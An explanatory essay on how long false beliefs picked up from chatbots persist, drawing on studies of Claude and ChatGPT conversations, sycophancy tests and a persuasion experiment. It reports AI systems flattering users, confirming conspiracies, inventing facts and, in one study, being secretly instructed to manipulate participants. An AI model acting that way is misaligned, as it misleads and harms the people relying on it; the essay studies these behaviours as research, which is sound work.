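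None of these methods can show why a sister has stopped phoning, because her motives have no known rates and no answer key. But a person can forecast what she will do. If the chatbot says she is resentful, the person might write down a prediction that she will refuse a friendly invitation to lunch, then send one. If she accepts, the person has at least one reason to doubt the chatbot's account and can ask her about the rest at lunch.

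## Where do AI-induced false beliefs appear to last longest?

Studies of false beliefs about code, health, politics and family life use such different methods that their results can't be compared to show where such beliefs last longest. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The paper examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and estimated how often conversations on each subject could distort what people believe, value or do, but not how long a distortion lasts.

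### How AI models rated the conversations

The sample came from one week in December 2025, and AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded conversations that were purely technical, only asked for facts, or involved harmful requests, which left about 110,000, or 7 per cent of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, that they would leave moral judgements to Claude, and that they would let Claude make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner. Telling a user that their neighbour might well be spying on them through the television counted as a moderate risk of false belief, and confirming an elaborate conspiracy over dozens of messages counted as severe. A severe risk of false belief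 appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300.

The table gives the share of conversations rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks. The last column covers conversations in which users showed signs that the harm had happened, by stating a false belief or regretting something they had done on Claude's advice.

| Subject | Moderate or severe risk | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
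| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 0.57% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | 0.65% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 0.34% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| Science and technology | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| Software development | near 0% | under 0.1% |

These figures come from a chart in a summary that Anthropic published. The paper gives lower numbers, about 8 per cent for relationships and 5 per cent each for society and health, but relationships rank highest in both.

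The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, and the two matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The 96 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

The raters also could not check whether most of the beliefs were false. The conversations that put users at risk of false beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and the raters were instructed to treat any confident claim about this as a distortion. If Claude told a user that their boyfriend was definitely a narcissist, the raters would count the conversation as a risk even if he was one. The user would still have an AI-induced false belief in the sense of being surer than the evidence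 warrants, but later events might never contradict it.

### Why software scores near zero

The low figure for software is partly a result of the method. Purely technical conversations never reached the second model, which was instructed not to count incorrect code or wrong calculations as distortions of reality. A conversation in which Claude invented a Git command would therefore not have counted. The filter may also have removed some lasting errors on other subjects, such as a false answer to a purely factual question about whether vitamins prevent colds.

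For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI to label 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, including technical ones, that ChatGPT users had agreed to make public. Something went wrong in 63 per cent of them, and in 79 per cent of those cases the user gave no sign of a problem. Of the ten most common subjects, software development was most strongly linked to failures that users openly complained about. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the answers and tend to object when one is wrong.

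But a user who says nothing has not necessarily been fooled. The most common pattern was that the user left abruptly, and some who left had surely noticed the error. In 63 per cent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a complaint fell to 50 per cent.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 42 to under 10 per cent. People are therefore likely to get fewer false beliefs from chatbots now. But nobody replied to the new answers, so the test could not show whether users would notice the remaining errors.

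### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

Sharma and colleagues' most suggestive finding about how long false beliefs last is a contrast between users who sent messages Claude had written and users who adopted false beliefs. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives a message that Claude had drafted or helped to word. Many regretted it as soon as the other person blocked or rejected them or the quarrel got worse, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe, for example, that an intelligence agency was watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or confronted people because of these beliefs, and some had lost money or got into legal trouble, but most of the group still held the beliefs.

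Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 per cent of all ratings were positive. The share was well below that for conversations in which users regretted an action, and above it for those in which users had adopted a false belief.

This is what we would expect if experience corrects the mistake of sending a hurtful message but not a false belief about secret surveillance. A partner usually answers a hurtful message within hours, and the sender knows which message provoked the answer. A belief about secret surveillance gets no such reply. The users who believed they were under surveillance treated technical faults and coincidences as evidence for it. Some people who came to believe they had a cosmic mission cited the agreement of other AI systems as further proof.

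But much of the contrast comes from the definitions. A conversation counted as a harmful action only if the user regretted the action or said that it didn't reflect their own judgement. Someone who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result would not have counted, so the study can't show what share of AI-written messages people regret. A conversation counted as a false belief if the user declared themselves convinced of something false, so unsurprisingly most people in that group were convinced. That definition also included people who said they felt foolish for having believed Claude, and neither definition explains why such people seem to have been rare.

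The two groups had also made different kinds of mistake. Someone may regret a message because it didn't sound like them without discovering that any of their beliefs were false.

The larger difficulty is that Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and did not follow users afterwards. A user who discovered the truth a month later and never told Claude would still appear in the data as a satisfied believer. Ratings were also optional, and users who had just said that Claude opened their eyes had had little time to find out otherwise. The descriptions of what happened are based on about 50 conversations in each group, although the overall rates imply that the sample contained about 720 with signs of an adopted false belief and 270 with a regretted action.

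### Many errors or long-lasting ones?

A high rate of risky conversations on a subject could mean that chatbots make more errors there, that the errors last longer, or both. Suppose a group picks up 700 false beliefs a week about code, each lasting a day, and 20 a week about their families, each lasting two years. A study of one week's conversations would find 35 times as many errors about code. But at any moment the group would hold about 100 false beliefs about code and more than 2,000 about their families. Sharma and colleagues' rates are like the weekly counts, and nobody has counts of the false beliefs people hold at a given moment.

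Chatbots seem to make more errors about relationships, at least by being too agreeable. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, eight models failed 57 per cent of the scenarios about family and friends, 40 per cent of those about health, finance and law, and 30 per cent of those about science and technology. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which users sought personal advice. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

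Part of the reason may be that users argue more about relationships. They pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of those conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent on other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did (18 per cent against 9). A programmer who objects to an answer can usually paste in an error message as new evidence, so if the chatbot changes its answer to agree, the answer will tend to improve. Someone who objects to an answer about their partner can usually offer only more of their own side of the story, so the same change will tend to make the answer worse.

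The rate of such errors also varies between models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations of this kind and found about half as much sycophancy in its relationship advice as in the previous version's. The rates from December 2025 therefore probably overstate the risk from current models. But this improvement would not help a user who believed a mistaken answer in December 2025 discover the mistake.

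Chatbots may also persuade people more easily on some subjects than on others. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to favour one side and, in some conversations, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

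On investments, both versions of the AI changed people's minds more often than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake a bonus payment on their choice. On supplements, the AI without the manipulative tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards. Neither version significantly affected whether people gave up money for a trial of the supplement. Results in India differed from the other two countries on almost every measure, so a ranking of topics from one country may not hold in another.

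People could be slow to discover that they were wrong even on subjects where they are hard to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues could not test this because they measured people's views straight after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, has the same limit and lists it as a question for later research. Ethics also make it hard to study how long harmful false beliefs last, because researchers who cause them ought to correct them. Akbulut and colleagues told everyone at the end that the funds and supplements were invented, and used a quiz to make sure that people had understood.

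### Ten false beliefs compared

Without such measurements, the best available guide is to ask which steps of correction would fail for a particular belief: acting on it, soon seeing an outcome that reveals the error, or tracing that outcome back to the belief. The table does this for ten false claims a chatbot might make.

| False belief | What gets in the way of correction | How long it might last | Measured or inferred? |
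|---|---|---|---|
| "git undo" reverses the last change | Nothing | Seconds | Inferred from how Git works |
| An invented court case is real | The lawyer may not look it up | Days, if an opponent checks | Measured only for errors that courts dealt with |
| This login page is secure | It works normally until someone attacks it | Months or years | Overconfidence measured straight after the task, with early AI assistants; duration inferred |
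| Vinegar cures a sore throat | The throat gets better anyway | Years | Illusion measured with invented patients and no AI; duration inferred |
| Beetroot juice can replace blood pressure tablets | High blood pressure causes no symptoms | Until someone measures it, or a stroke | Inferred |
| A harmless food is dangerous | The person never eats it | Decades | Inferred |
| A new tax closed the town's shops | Nobody sees the same town without the tax | Months for the opinion, perhaps longer for the claim | Opinions measured: Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% of the effect left after 5–10 months; belief in the claim inferred |
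| You are an exceptional judge of character | People remember their successes better | Years | Fading memory of bad results measured over a month, without AI; the rest inferred |
| Your partner is losing interest in you | The partner's behaviour has several explanations, and suspicion can change it | Months, or until the two talk frankly | Effect of AI approval on feeling in the right measured straight after a chat; duration inferred |
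| Someone is secretly watching you | The believer counts objections as part of the plot | Months or years | Seen in the chat logs of 19 people, including those that Mehta and colleagues analysed; duration inferred |

None of the ten domains has a measurement of how long the false belief itself lasts. Apart from the court filings, the political experiments and the chat logs, the measurements either stop within minutes of the conversation or don't involve AI.

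Ranking whole subjects can mislead, since the Git command and the login page are both software. A subject's average depends on which questions people ask about it, and the studies of Claude sorted conversations by topic but did not record how easily people could check the answers.

Untested beliefs can also fade, as most of the effect of the political conversations did. For a false belief to last for years, nothing must correct it and something must keep bringing it to mind, such as a habit. Someone who takes a useless tablet every morning, or checks every menu for a harmless ingredient, is reminded of the belief each time without finding out whether it is true. So is someone who lives with a partner they suspect of losing interest. The effects of a tax usually come up less often, except for people who follow politics closely or whose friends keep repeating the claim.

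If that is right, false beliefs about a person's own health, character and close relationships should last longer than most false beliefs about politics, even though people rarely get clear feedback on either. This is an inference from how people forget and how habits work, and a follow-up study could overturn it.

Some beliefs also survive events that would end others. A single blood pressure reading is enough to expose the false belief about beetroot juice, and a person who avoids a food may one day eat it by accident and feel fine. A partner can deny losing interest, though a suspicious person may not believe it. A denial can strengthen the belief in secret watchers, which is probably the hardest of the ten to correct. That belief also seems to be among the rarest. Claude posed a severe risk of false belief in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a moderate risk in 1 in 245, and a milder risk in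 about 1 in 60. Many more people probably hold a modest false belief about their health or their partner, which causes them little trouble and so gives them little reason to question it.
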